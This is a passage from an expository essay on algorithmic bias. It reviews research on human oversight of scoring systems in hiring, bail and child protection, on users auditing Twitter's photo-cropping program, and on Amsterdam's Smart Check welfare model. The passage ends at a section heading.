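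An auditor that finds groups itself removes one of these choices, because nobody has to list in advance the groups that might be harmed. But Kim's auditor still relies on the labels in its examples being correct. If those labels are past hiring decisions, it will enforce any discrimination they contain.

Better statistics can't settle whether a system is fair either, as Hardt and colleagues prove with two imaginary credit scores. One score uses a stand-in for ethnicity, such as the profession of someone's great-great-grandfather, and the other uses only wealth, which directly affects whether people can repay. Most people would find the first much more objectionable. Yet the researchers chose the numbers so that scores, groups and repayments follow exactly the same pattern in both cases, and no algorithm given only these three things can distinguish them. They therefore recommend using their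 measure to find possible unfairness for people to investigate, not to prove that a system is fair.

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) argue that the moral part of setting limits for general-purpose AI should not belong to a safety team or its managers alone, and should draw on what society as a whole finds acceptable. Engineers in mature fields such as bridge building don't need a public debate about each limit, because they can look up an acceptable one in a standard that legislators have approved. General-purpose AI has no such standards yet.

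Meta's monitor comes closer to this than most because its limits are public and were negotiated with a government department. But the negotiators also decided to count displays instead of people. The only parties to the settlement were Meta and the government, so it didn't include people looking for a flat, who would probably have noticed the difference.

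## Can the people who work with a system catch its biased outputs?

Many organisations let a program make recommendations but leave the decision to a person. A recruiter may see a program's ranking of CVs before choosing whom to interview, and a caseworker may see a risk score before deciding whether to visit a family. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review as of 2024. Human reviewers could catch biased outputs that automated checks miss.

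The people who work with a system have to notice bias before they can correct it, and bias rarely shows in a single case. Suppose a program recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees ten of each will typically find that it recommended five men and four women. But a fair program that recommended 45% of each would also pick more men than women in about four such batches out of ten, so the recruiter has no reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who does suspect bias still needs to know what the right decision would have been and have the time and authority to override the program. The overrides must also be fair, or they will replace one bias with another.

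### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. It can cause errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where someone follows the system's bad advice despite evidence against it. Much of the research concerns pilots in highly automated cockpits, but the problem also occurs in police work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

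People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful program after seeing it fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Either mistake is hard to prove in a particular case. A reviewer who agrees with a program may have deferred to it or reached the same conclusion independently. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many decisions the correct result is difficult or impossible to identify. Nobody knows, for instance, how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers control what the program recommends.

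### Following biased hiring advice

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job and gave them four minutes to read the CVs. Four candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any choice that included him. Each remaining choice therefore favoured one race by two to one.

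They first chose candidates without recommendations, then chose candidates for three other jobs with recommendations from a simulated AI. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased ones favored White candidates as often as three real language models had, or reversed that preference. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

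| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups almost equally without biased advice, but they reproduced the AI's moderate biases almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted severe biases slightly, but even people who considered the recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI recommended only candidates who weren't White, these people became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

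The candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing by following the AI. The experiment therefore shows how people choose between equally good candidates, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would accept a recommendation they had good reason to reject. Still, recruiters often have to choose between similar CVs, and a program that favours the same group every time can exclude many people.

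### Overrides that add bias

Reviewers can also introduce bias by disagreeing with a program. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied how people use risk assessments, scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants predicted less accurately than the risk assessment even when they could see its prediction, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the assessment's. Using the risk assessment also led them to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for White ones.

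Even when a program treats two groups equally, the people using it can make unequal decisions by overriding it more often for one group. Suppose a program recommends releasing 70 of 100 Black defendants and 70 of 100 White defendants before trial. If judges reject 20% of the release recommendations for Black defendants and 10% of those for White defendants, but otherwise follow the program, they will release 56 Black defendants and 63 White defendants. Testing only the program's recommendations would not reveal this gap.

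*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research by Alex Albright on how Kentucky judges used risk scores. After the state introduced the scores, judges overrode low and moderate ones more often for Black defendants than for White defendants. Judges in counties with a larger White population also followed the scores more closely. Both differences widened the racial gap in detention.

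A score may also change what a reviewer considers. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) warns that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if they make people focus on risk at the expense of other values. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk in simulated bail or sentencing decisions. A judge might then give less thought to what jail would do to someone who has not been convicted, and could make a worse decision even when following an accurate score.

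### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that they share two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people can't do what these policies require. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one from scratch.

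The second flaw is that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, since there is no reason to use the score if it must not change any sentence, and its faults matter if it may.

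Oversight can also shift the blame to staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it. In Green's view, the leaders and the companies were more responsible for the arrest than the people who acted on the match.

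Green opposes letting algorithms run unsupervised. He proposes requiring agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. Green also argues that some systems would be unjust because of their purpose, even if reviewers corrected every error. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself, which better matching would make more effective.

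### When reviewers know more than the model

The main reply to Green's first point is that reviewers can correct a program when they have information it lacks. The best-known example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016, a program has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. It flags the highest-risk reports for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to overrule these flags.

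De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction. After the launch, a technical fault caused some database searches to return zeros, so staff saw some wrong scores. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports but 57% of those the program had flagged by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to support services, compared with 15% of the others.

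Staff could correct faulty scores because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the original records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, so it is unclear whether new employees would do as well. They only had to judge each report on its own facts, and they seem to have corrected many scores without discovering the fault behind them. They were better at spotting dangers the program had missed than its false alarms, so this kind of review would give less protection to a family wrongly scored as dangerous.

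Racial bias is a separate problem from incorrect zeros in the data, because it can be present even when every record is correct. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every high-scoring report.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
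|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the program | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Program alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the program | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the program's racial disparity. Part of the reduction came from staff investigating fewer children overall, but the ratio between the groups also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16. The gap was already about this size before the program was introduced, so staff kept the program from widening it but hardly narrowed it. The figures can't show which decisions were right, because some of the remaining gap could reflect real differences in risk.

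The strongest evidence that people and programs can work well together comes from a randomised trial in another American county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to child-protection services. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could also see a score that predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score.

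The teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it, but later hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, while a combined measure of harm met it. The teams didn't simply investigate more children with high scores. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the latest report's new information, which the program didn't have.

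The trial also suggests that a program can reduce bias among reviewers. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with the score investigated Black children and others at similar rates. But only 170 of the children were Black, and one of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

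Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the program had made all the decisions. Even on assumptions that favoured the program, the teams with the score did slightly better than the program would have alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that people and the program complemented each other, but their estimate doesn't rule out that the program alone would have done equally well.

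These studies weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but only for reviewers who, like the hotline workers, have information the program lacks. A hotline worker hears a caller describe what happened last night, whereas a recruiter often has only the CV that the program has processed, as Wilson's participants did. The trial is also the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to provide before they rely on oversight. It doesn't resolve his second point, because even a good reviewer can be blamed for a fault in the system.

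### Designs for better review

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the program's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study chose fairly when they had no recommendation, which suggests that deciding first could help recruiters. But in the child-protection trial, the teams that decided without the score had the wider racial gap. Deciding first preserves a reviewer's own judgement, including any bias in it. It also takes time, because the reviewer has to read every case in full. Wilson and colleagues mention a company that reported cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening, and much of that saving would disappear if recruiters had to decide first.

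Training reviewers to recognise bias is cheaper, but the evidence for it is weak. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures to see whether they associate a race with high or low status. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when the test came first.

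In the paper, those who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. The order of the tasks significantly changed how far participants' racial preferences depended on the status of the job, but no direct comparison between the two orders was significant. The finding also concerns stereotypes about jobs, not how closely people followed the AI. Green cites research in which training aimed at automation bias itself helped somewhat but did not eliminate the problem, even when people had explicit instructions to check the system. Aylin Caliskan, who co-wrote the study, told the university, "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI."

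Organisations can also let the program decide clear cases and send only uncertain ones to a person, who then has more time for each. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe such a method for medical diagnosis that was more accurate than either people or the model alone. In the child-protection trial, almost all the benefit came from complex cases, such as those where the team recorded uncertainty in its notes. But this is better evidence for spending time on hard cases than for automating easy ones, because the teams reviewed every case and the uncertainty was their own rather than the program's.

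This design has a serious weakness as a way to reduce bias, because a program can be both biased and certain. If an employer rarely hired women in the past, a program trained on its records may give a well-qualified woman a 3% chance of being a good candidate. It would treat her as a clear rejection, and no recruiter would see her CV. An organisation could partly guard against this by also sending reviewers a random sample of the clear cases.

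Review by several people may also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automation when they had to account for their decisions to others. In the child-protection trial, the score improved equity more in larger teams, though the researchers did not assign workers to teams at random. A group is more likely to include someone who questions the score, but group review takes more staff time.

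None of these designs lets a reviewer see a pattern spread over hundreds of cases, which shows up only when someone counts the outcomes. If the hiring program in the earlier example assessed 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would recommend about 500 men and 400 women, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. An organisation could regularly compile such figures for the program's recommendations, the reviewers' overrides and the final decisions. Comparing all three would show whether a gap came from the program, as in Allegheny County, or from the people who overrode it, as in Kentucky.

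But the counts have to be right. Stapleton and colleagues first reported that Allegheny's program was 4.5 points more accurate than its staff. When the county sent them corrected records, the staff were 2 points more accurate, and the researchers withdrew the claim. Counts also can't show which of the rejected women a recruiter should have invited. A recruiter who sees the gap can look at women's CVs more carefully, but usually can't retrain the program or stop using it, so the figures also have to reach someone who can.

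## What can affected people contribute that others cannot?

Rejected applicants and benefit claimants live with the consequences of a system's outputs, while the recruiters and caseworkers who handle those outputs seldom do. There are two separate arguments for involving applicants and claimants in finding and reducing bias.

The knowledge argument for involving affected people is that they notice harms testers didn't think to look for, because they know their own language, community and circumstances. The legitimacy argument is that they should have a say in a system because they bear its errors, even if they know nothing its developers don't. These arguments can justify different arrangements. A council that hired a former claimant to test its fraud program might learn about every fault claimants would have reported, but current claimants would still have no say in how the council used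 it. Giving claimants seats on the committee that approved the program would give them a say even if they never found a fault.

### What testers miss

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning program. The team learned only after the program's release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Other faults appear only in particular circumstances. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. To find this error, a tester would have to read Persian and think to try the same sentence with several countries.

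For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI products. One interviewee worked on a language product whose developers did not speak the language. Another's team had invented users to stand in for real ones, then realised that these characters reflected only the team's own assumptions.

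Affected people's knowledge is more useful for finding bias in how a system portrays them than in what it decides about them, because they seldom see anyone else's decision to compare with their own. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which users found faults, and most involved output people could see for themselves, such as a translation, a search result or a cropped photograph. None involved a program that screens job applicants or decides benefit claims.

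### Reporting a fault

People have the least power when they can only report a fault and wait for the company to respond. Guests on Booking.com were in this position when they found that the site gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10 even if they chose the lowest mark in every category. They couldn't contact one another through the site, so they complained in their reviews. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think these changes were probably an indirect result of the complaints. The case didn't involve protected attributes, but it suggests that scattered reports can be enough to get a fault fixed when anyone can verify it.

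Four of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed had built a reporting function into their product. Companies that do this then have to decide which reports matter. When they pay many people to label the same item, they usually accept the majority's answer, but with user reports the majority can be wrong. One interviewee gave the example of a sentence that everyone finds harmless except "auditor number 39", who has noticed a real problem. Companies also give some users more attention than others. Another interviewee said that if a large group of researchers at a major institute and a single user at a community college both complained, the business team would have to put the researchers first.

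### How Twitter users tested a photo-cropping program

From 2018, Twitter used a machine-learning model to crop photographs for previews. The model was trained on records of where people look in pictures. It scored every region, and the program centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 a user posted a picture of himself next to a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him. He swapped the two sides, and the preview still showed only him.

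Other users then ran their own tests. One made a long picture with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Users also varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and one ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs.

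Twitter first replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, which stated that the company's analyses had found no racial or gender bias but that it should have anticipated the potential for harm. Its researchers then tested the program on a larger set of faces, pairing people of different races and genders at random and counting which face it chose. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as differences from an even split. For the third complaint in the table, the researchers looked at 100 pictures of men and 100 of women.

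| Users' complaint | Result of Twitter's test |
|---|---|
| The program prefers White people to Black people | 4% in favour of White people (7% among women, 2% among men) |
| The program prefers men to women | 8% in favour of women |
| The program shows women's bodies instead of their faces | About 3 in 100 crops missed the head, for women and men alike |

The users were right about race but wrong about men and women, and the average racial preference was much weaker than the Obama pictures suggested. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the full account of the test, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) agree with a user's point that single examples can't prove a systematic pattern. They also explain that the program could turn a slight preference into a large one because it used only the highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.49, the first would get the whole preview.

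Twitter's reassuring result about women's bodies did not hold for every kind of picture. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane noticed in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that the examples users had posted came from events such as the Emmy awards, where celebrities pose in front of a wall of logos. They collected 336 full-length photographs of women at such events, and 138 of Twitter's crops (41%) focused on the body. The program had usually picked a logo or an accessory that happened to be level with the woman's body. Google's and Apple's cropping programs almost always kept the face, so the fault was avoidable.

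Prabhu and colleagues included no men in their experiment, so it can't show that women fared worse than men, and they deliberately chose pictures likely to trigger the problem. But Twitter's random sample had missed the problem, and the researchers knew where to look only because of the users' examples. The users supplied the questions and some of the evidence, and it took larger tests to find out how far they were right.

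In 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full and giving users an accurate preview before they posted. It concluded that how to crop a picture is "a decision best made by people". Yee and colleagues had recommended this partly because a program that treated every group equally would still have left people without control over how they appeared.

Publicity probably strongly influenced the outcome. In January 2019 a user had complained that, in a picture posted by the news site VentureBeat, the same program cropped out the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Few people joined in, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more attentive to the racial case in 2020, but do not settle the question.

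### Audits that companies organise

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that Twitter launched a similar contest in July 2021 to find bias in its cropping program, with $7,000 in prizes. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winner showed that the program favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. The next two entries showed that it disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English writing over Arabic. Twitter's own study had tested only race and gender.

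By then, Twitter had already stopped cropping standard photographs automatically. The contest could still add to what people knew about the biases of the program, which Twitter was retiring. Entrants also didn't have to belong to the groups the program treated badly. Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed Twitter's openness but said that companies also need internal teams to deal with bias and harm. Outsiders who compete for a prize once can't check every new version of a product. Bias Buccaneers, a later project in OECD OPSI's case collection, involved Microsoft and Oracle in its first bounty, and its organizers hoped to hold at least two more in 2023.

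In 2022 Lam and colleagues introduced IndieLabel, a tool that helps ordinary users find and flag possible biases and write an audit report for the people who can act on it. Users therefore interpret examples themselves rather than only submitting them to experts, but the company still decides what to do with the report.

Many companies are wary of such reports. Half of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed mentioned the risk to their company's reputation. One said users had looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Eight said companies give some users' problems priority over others'. One interviewee's colleagues wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve tests with a marginalised community, but none existed because nobody had counted that community as users. The interviewees were all committed to making AI fairer and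 had experience working with users, so the average company probably does less.

### Consultation during design

Involving affected people earlier can change how developers define the problem. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees worked on a program that used a database "full of rich white people" to predict who would donate to an institution. After talking to past donors from minorities who were missing from the database, the team redefined the problem and changed its plan for the model. Testing the finished program would probably not have prompted these changes, because those donors would have been missing from the test data too.

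Robertson and colleagues started even earlier, by asking people what they wanted built. Their workshop in Sydney brought together 17 parents in their 50s and 60s who had migrated from China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Korea and Japan. Each cared full-time for an autistic adult son or daughter who needed a lot of support. In small groups, they designed technology to help them in daily life, and every group came up with a care robot. A Japanese father's group drew Doraemon, a blue robot cat from a manga series famous across much of Asia. Their Doraemon would stop his daughter from cutting her fingers, clean up after her, interpret her words for other carers and comfort her when she was sad.

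The researchers had expected anxiety because earlier groups of mostly White service providers had worried that AI would take over jobs and remove the human element from care. They also learned that the parents wanted an interpreter because some of their sons and daughters speak little and services are available only in English, so the parents speak English to them even when their own English is limited. A developer could test a speech program separately on migrants and on autistic people and still not know how well it would work in a conversation between the two.

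The adult children did not take part. The robots in the parents' designs would watch over their children and control their behaviour. Robertson and colleagues point out that this future is ideal from the carers' perspective, but not necessarily from that of the people in their care. The parents' extensive knowledge of their children's lives makes them valuable informants, but their wishes can't replace their children's.

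The workshop was also limited because the researchers learned what the parents lacked but not what the parents thought of the products companies were likely to offer them. The parents imagined a companion that would belong to the household like a pet, while much of the technology now entering care consists of apps that remind people to take their medicine and also monitor them and their carers. The researchers knew this but did not raise it because they wanted to hear the parents' own ideas. The workshop was research and not part of a product's development, so there was no system to change.

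### How well do other people understand benefit claimants?

If other people could accurately predict what benefit claimants want, there would be less need to ask claimants themselves. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested this with three surveys of 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In two of the surveys, participants considered AI programs that would handle benefit applications, most of them faster than public servants but more likely to reject people wrongly. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some claimants and non-claimants answered for themselves, while others predicted how the other group would answer.

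| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 (20% claimants) | 1,462 (48% claimants) |
| Waiting time with a public servant | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections that people would accept for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants scored the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants' scores | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
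| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' scores | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

On average, American non-claimants assumed that claimants felt much as they did, overestimating claimants' scores by about as much as the two groups really differed. British participants received a small payment for each accurate prediction, but non-claimants still allowed for only about a quarter of the real difference. The researchers found no credible evidence that people predicted better if they had claimed benefits in the past or knew a claimant.

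These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. Results from the third survey, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, suggest one source of the disagreement. Claimants gave wrongful rejections nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but they gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. An agency that promotes its system as fast may therefore appeal mainly to non-claimants.

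The surveys support the knowledge argument, since they confirm that outsiders misjudge claimants. But they also show that a questionnaire can correct the mistake, and an agency could run one without involving claimants in any decision. Dong and colleagues want agencies to involve potential claimants in design or to find technical ways of building in their preferences. An agency that only built in their preferences would know what claimants want without giving them a say, so anyone who insists on involving them in design also needs the legitimacy argument.

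### Contesting a decision or blocking a system

A right of appeal gives affected people some power over individual decisions. Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that claimants rejected by the AI could appeal to a public servant. The participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on how much AI they would accept. The Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), states that the appeal slightly increased trust, but the effect in the paper is so small that chance could explain it.

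The survey doesn't show that appeals are useless, because it measured attitudes rather than how many errors appeals correct. But claimants have good reasons to want more than an appeal. An appeal begins after the harm, and someone who needs the money for this month's rent may not be able to wait for the result. A successful appeal also corrects only one decision. An ombudsman or a legal right to an explanation could make appeals easier but would not remove the delay.

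People who sue a company need evidence, which is hard to get from outside it. Small business owners suspected that Yelp, a review site, hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They shared their experiences on Yelp's forum, tested their theory and, over the years, brought almost 700 lawsuits. According to Shen and colleagues, the case failed for lack of scientific evidence. The owners may have been wrong, but even if they were right, they would have had difficulty proving it because they couldn't inspect Yelp's filter.

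A veto would let affected people stop a system. None of the cases above involved one, and Amsterdam's Participation Council, which speaks for benefit recipients, could only advise the city. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees said that developers audit a product for mistakes, while users may believe it shouldn't exist. Twitter's users ended up with something close to a veto, because they could decide how most of their photographs appeared. Claimants can't approve their own claims, so a veto over a benefits system would have to belong to a group, which would need a fair way to reach a decision.

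### Criticisms of participation

Companies can invite people to contribute in order to look responsible, then ignore what they say. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees feared that an organisation would be "ethics-washing" if it didn't act on reports from its most marginalised users. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from security bounties, under which the person who finds a flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, then publishes it if the company hasn't fixed it. This would give companies time to respond and users some leverage. The rule would work well for a wrong label but less well for a system whose whole purpose people reject, because the company can't fix that by a deadline.

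Affected people may also end up doing work that companies should pay for. The Twitter users who swapped the politicians' ties did the company's testing for free. All 12 interviewees paid the users they recruited, but some didn't know how to pay for open-ended discussion, where it is unclear what counts as a contribution. Even paid work can harm the people doing it, because those best able to recognise a slur or stereotype are often its targets. Deng and colleagues compare them to content moderators, who can suffer lasting psychological harm.

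Participants are rarely typical of the people a system affects. The users who started the two Twitter campaigns had large followings, the carers in Sydney had belonged to a support group for about seven years, and half of Deng and colleagues' interviewees recruited mainly through existing contacts. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to find Japanese and Korean users to check its labels for the sea between their countries, which have disputed its name. How much this matters depends on why the company is consulting people. A report that a program calls mosques "churches" is useful whoever sends it, but if participation is supposed to make a system legitimate, the participants have to represent the people it will affect.

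Affected people also disagree with one another. When Robertson and colleagues chose words for their test of language models, they found that some people prefer "disabled person" and others "person with disability", while some Deaf and autistic communities reject the label of disability altogether. The researchers followed a style guide for journalists and called the result an imperfect compromise. Consultation may not settle such disagreements, but developers who consult nobody still have to choose a word, and they may not realise that anyone objects to it. Sometimes a system can accommodate the disagreement, for example by letting each user choose how it describes them. A benefits agency can't do this with fraud checks, because it has to apply the same rules to everyone.

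### Does participation reduce bias?

Few researchers seem to have checked whether involving affected people makes an AI system less biased. *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity* (Norz, Beeck and Ammenwerth, 2026) reviewed 22 studies on bias in medical AI and its consequences for patients. Many of the studies recommended ways to reduce bias or the barriers it creates, including participatory design, more representative data, better explanations and stronger human oversight. Some of the systems had features that might help, such as accessible interfaces. But explicit tests of whether any of these measures reduced bias or its effects on patients were "largely absent".

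The review covered only studies that discussed consequences for patients, so it could have missed technical experiments. It also defined bias broadly enough to include interfaces that older people find hard to use. Even so, if researchers had often tested participation as a remedy for bias, some of that work should have appeared in the review, because patients are an obvious group to consult. Only seven of the 22 studies considered more than one kind of disadvantage, such as old age combined with poor digital skills. Knowledge of such combinations is one of the main things affected people can offer.

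The Twitter case is better evidence that users can bring about change, but it is a single case. It also doesn't show that users can help developers build a fairer program, because Twitter's main remedy was to stop using the program for most photographs. To test that, several teams could develop the same system, some with affected people and some without, and an outsider could compare how much each system's error rates differed between groups of people. This would show whether affected people's knowledge had made the system fairer, but not whether they were entitled to a say in it. On the legitimacy argument, they would be entitled to one even if their involvement made no difference to the error rates.

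## What happened when one city tried all four interventions?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a program to choose which welfare applications city staff should investigate. The city adjusted the training data, chose a model that people could interpret and used software to test it for bias. It also had staff check the program's recommendations and asked benefit recipients to comment on the design. A live trial still showed signs of bias, and the city abandoned the program. Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

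### The aim

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay money that the applicant urgently needs. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*, cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

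Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer applications than caseworkers did, but to find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people from going into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the program would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

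Officials also knew the harm a bad system could do. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

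### The model and its training data

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that calculates each feature's contribution separately and then adds up the contributions, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score.

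The training data came from 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these records. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned any prejudices that past investigators had. The people in the records were also an unusual group, since more than half of them had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with.

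The city measured fairness by false positive share, the proportion of each group that the program flags without good reason. It had considered the false discovery rate, the proportion of flags that are wrong, but decided that this reflected the model's efficiency more than the burden on vulnerable groups. The choice fits the harm that officials were worried about, since an unnecessary home visit is just as unpleasant no matter how accurate the other flags are.

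### The Participation Council

In late 2021 the developers presented their plans to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city. After two more meetings, the members were still opposed. They thought it was discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of risk, and objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it was disproportionate to process every applicant's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop.

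The 3% figure probably understates what the city was looking for, which included honest mistakes. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because most applicants had done nothing wrong and the program would give all of them a risk score.

In response, the developers removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but they continued the project. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. The Participation Council could advise on the project but not stop it. The elected city council also had little say at this stage. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

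### The first test and the reweighting

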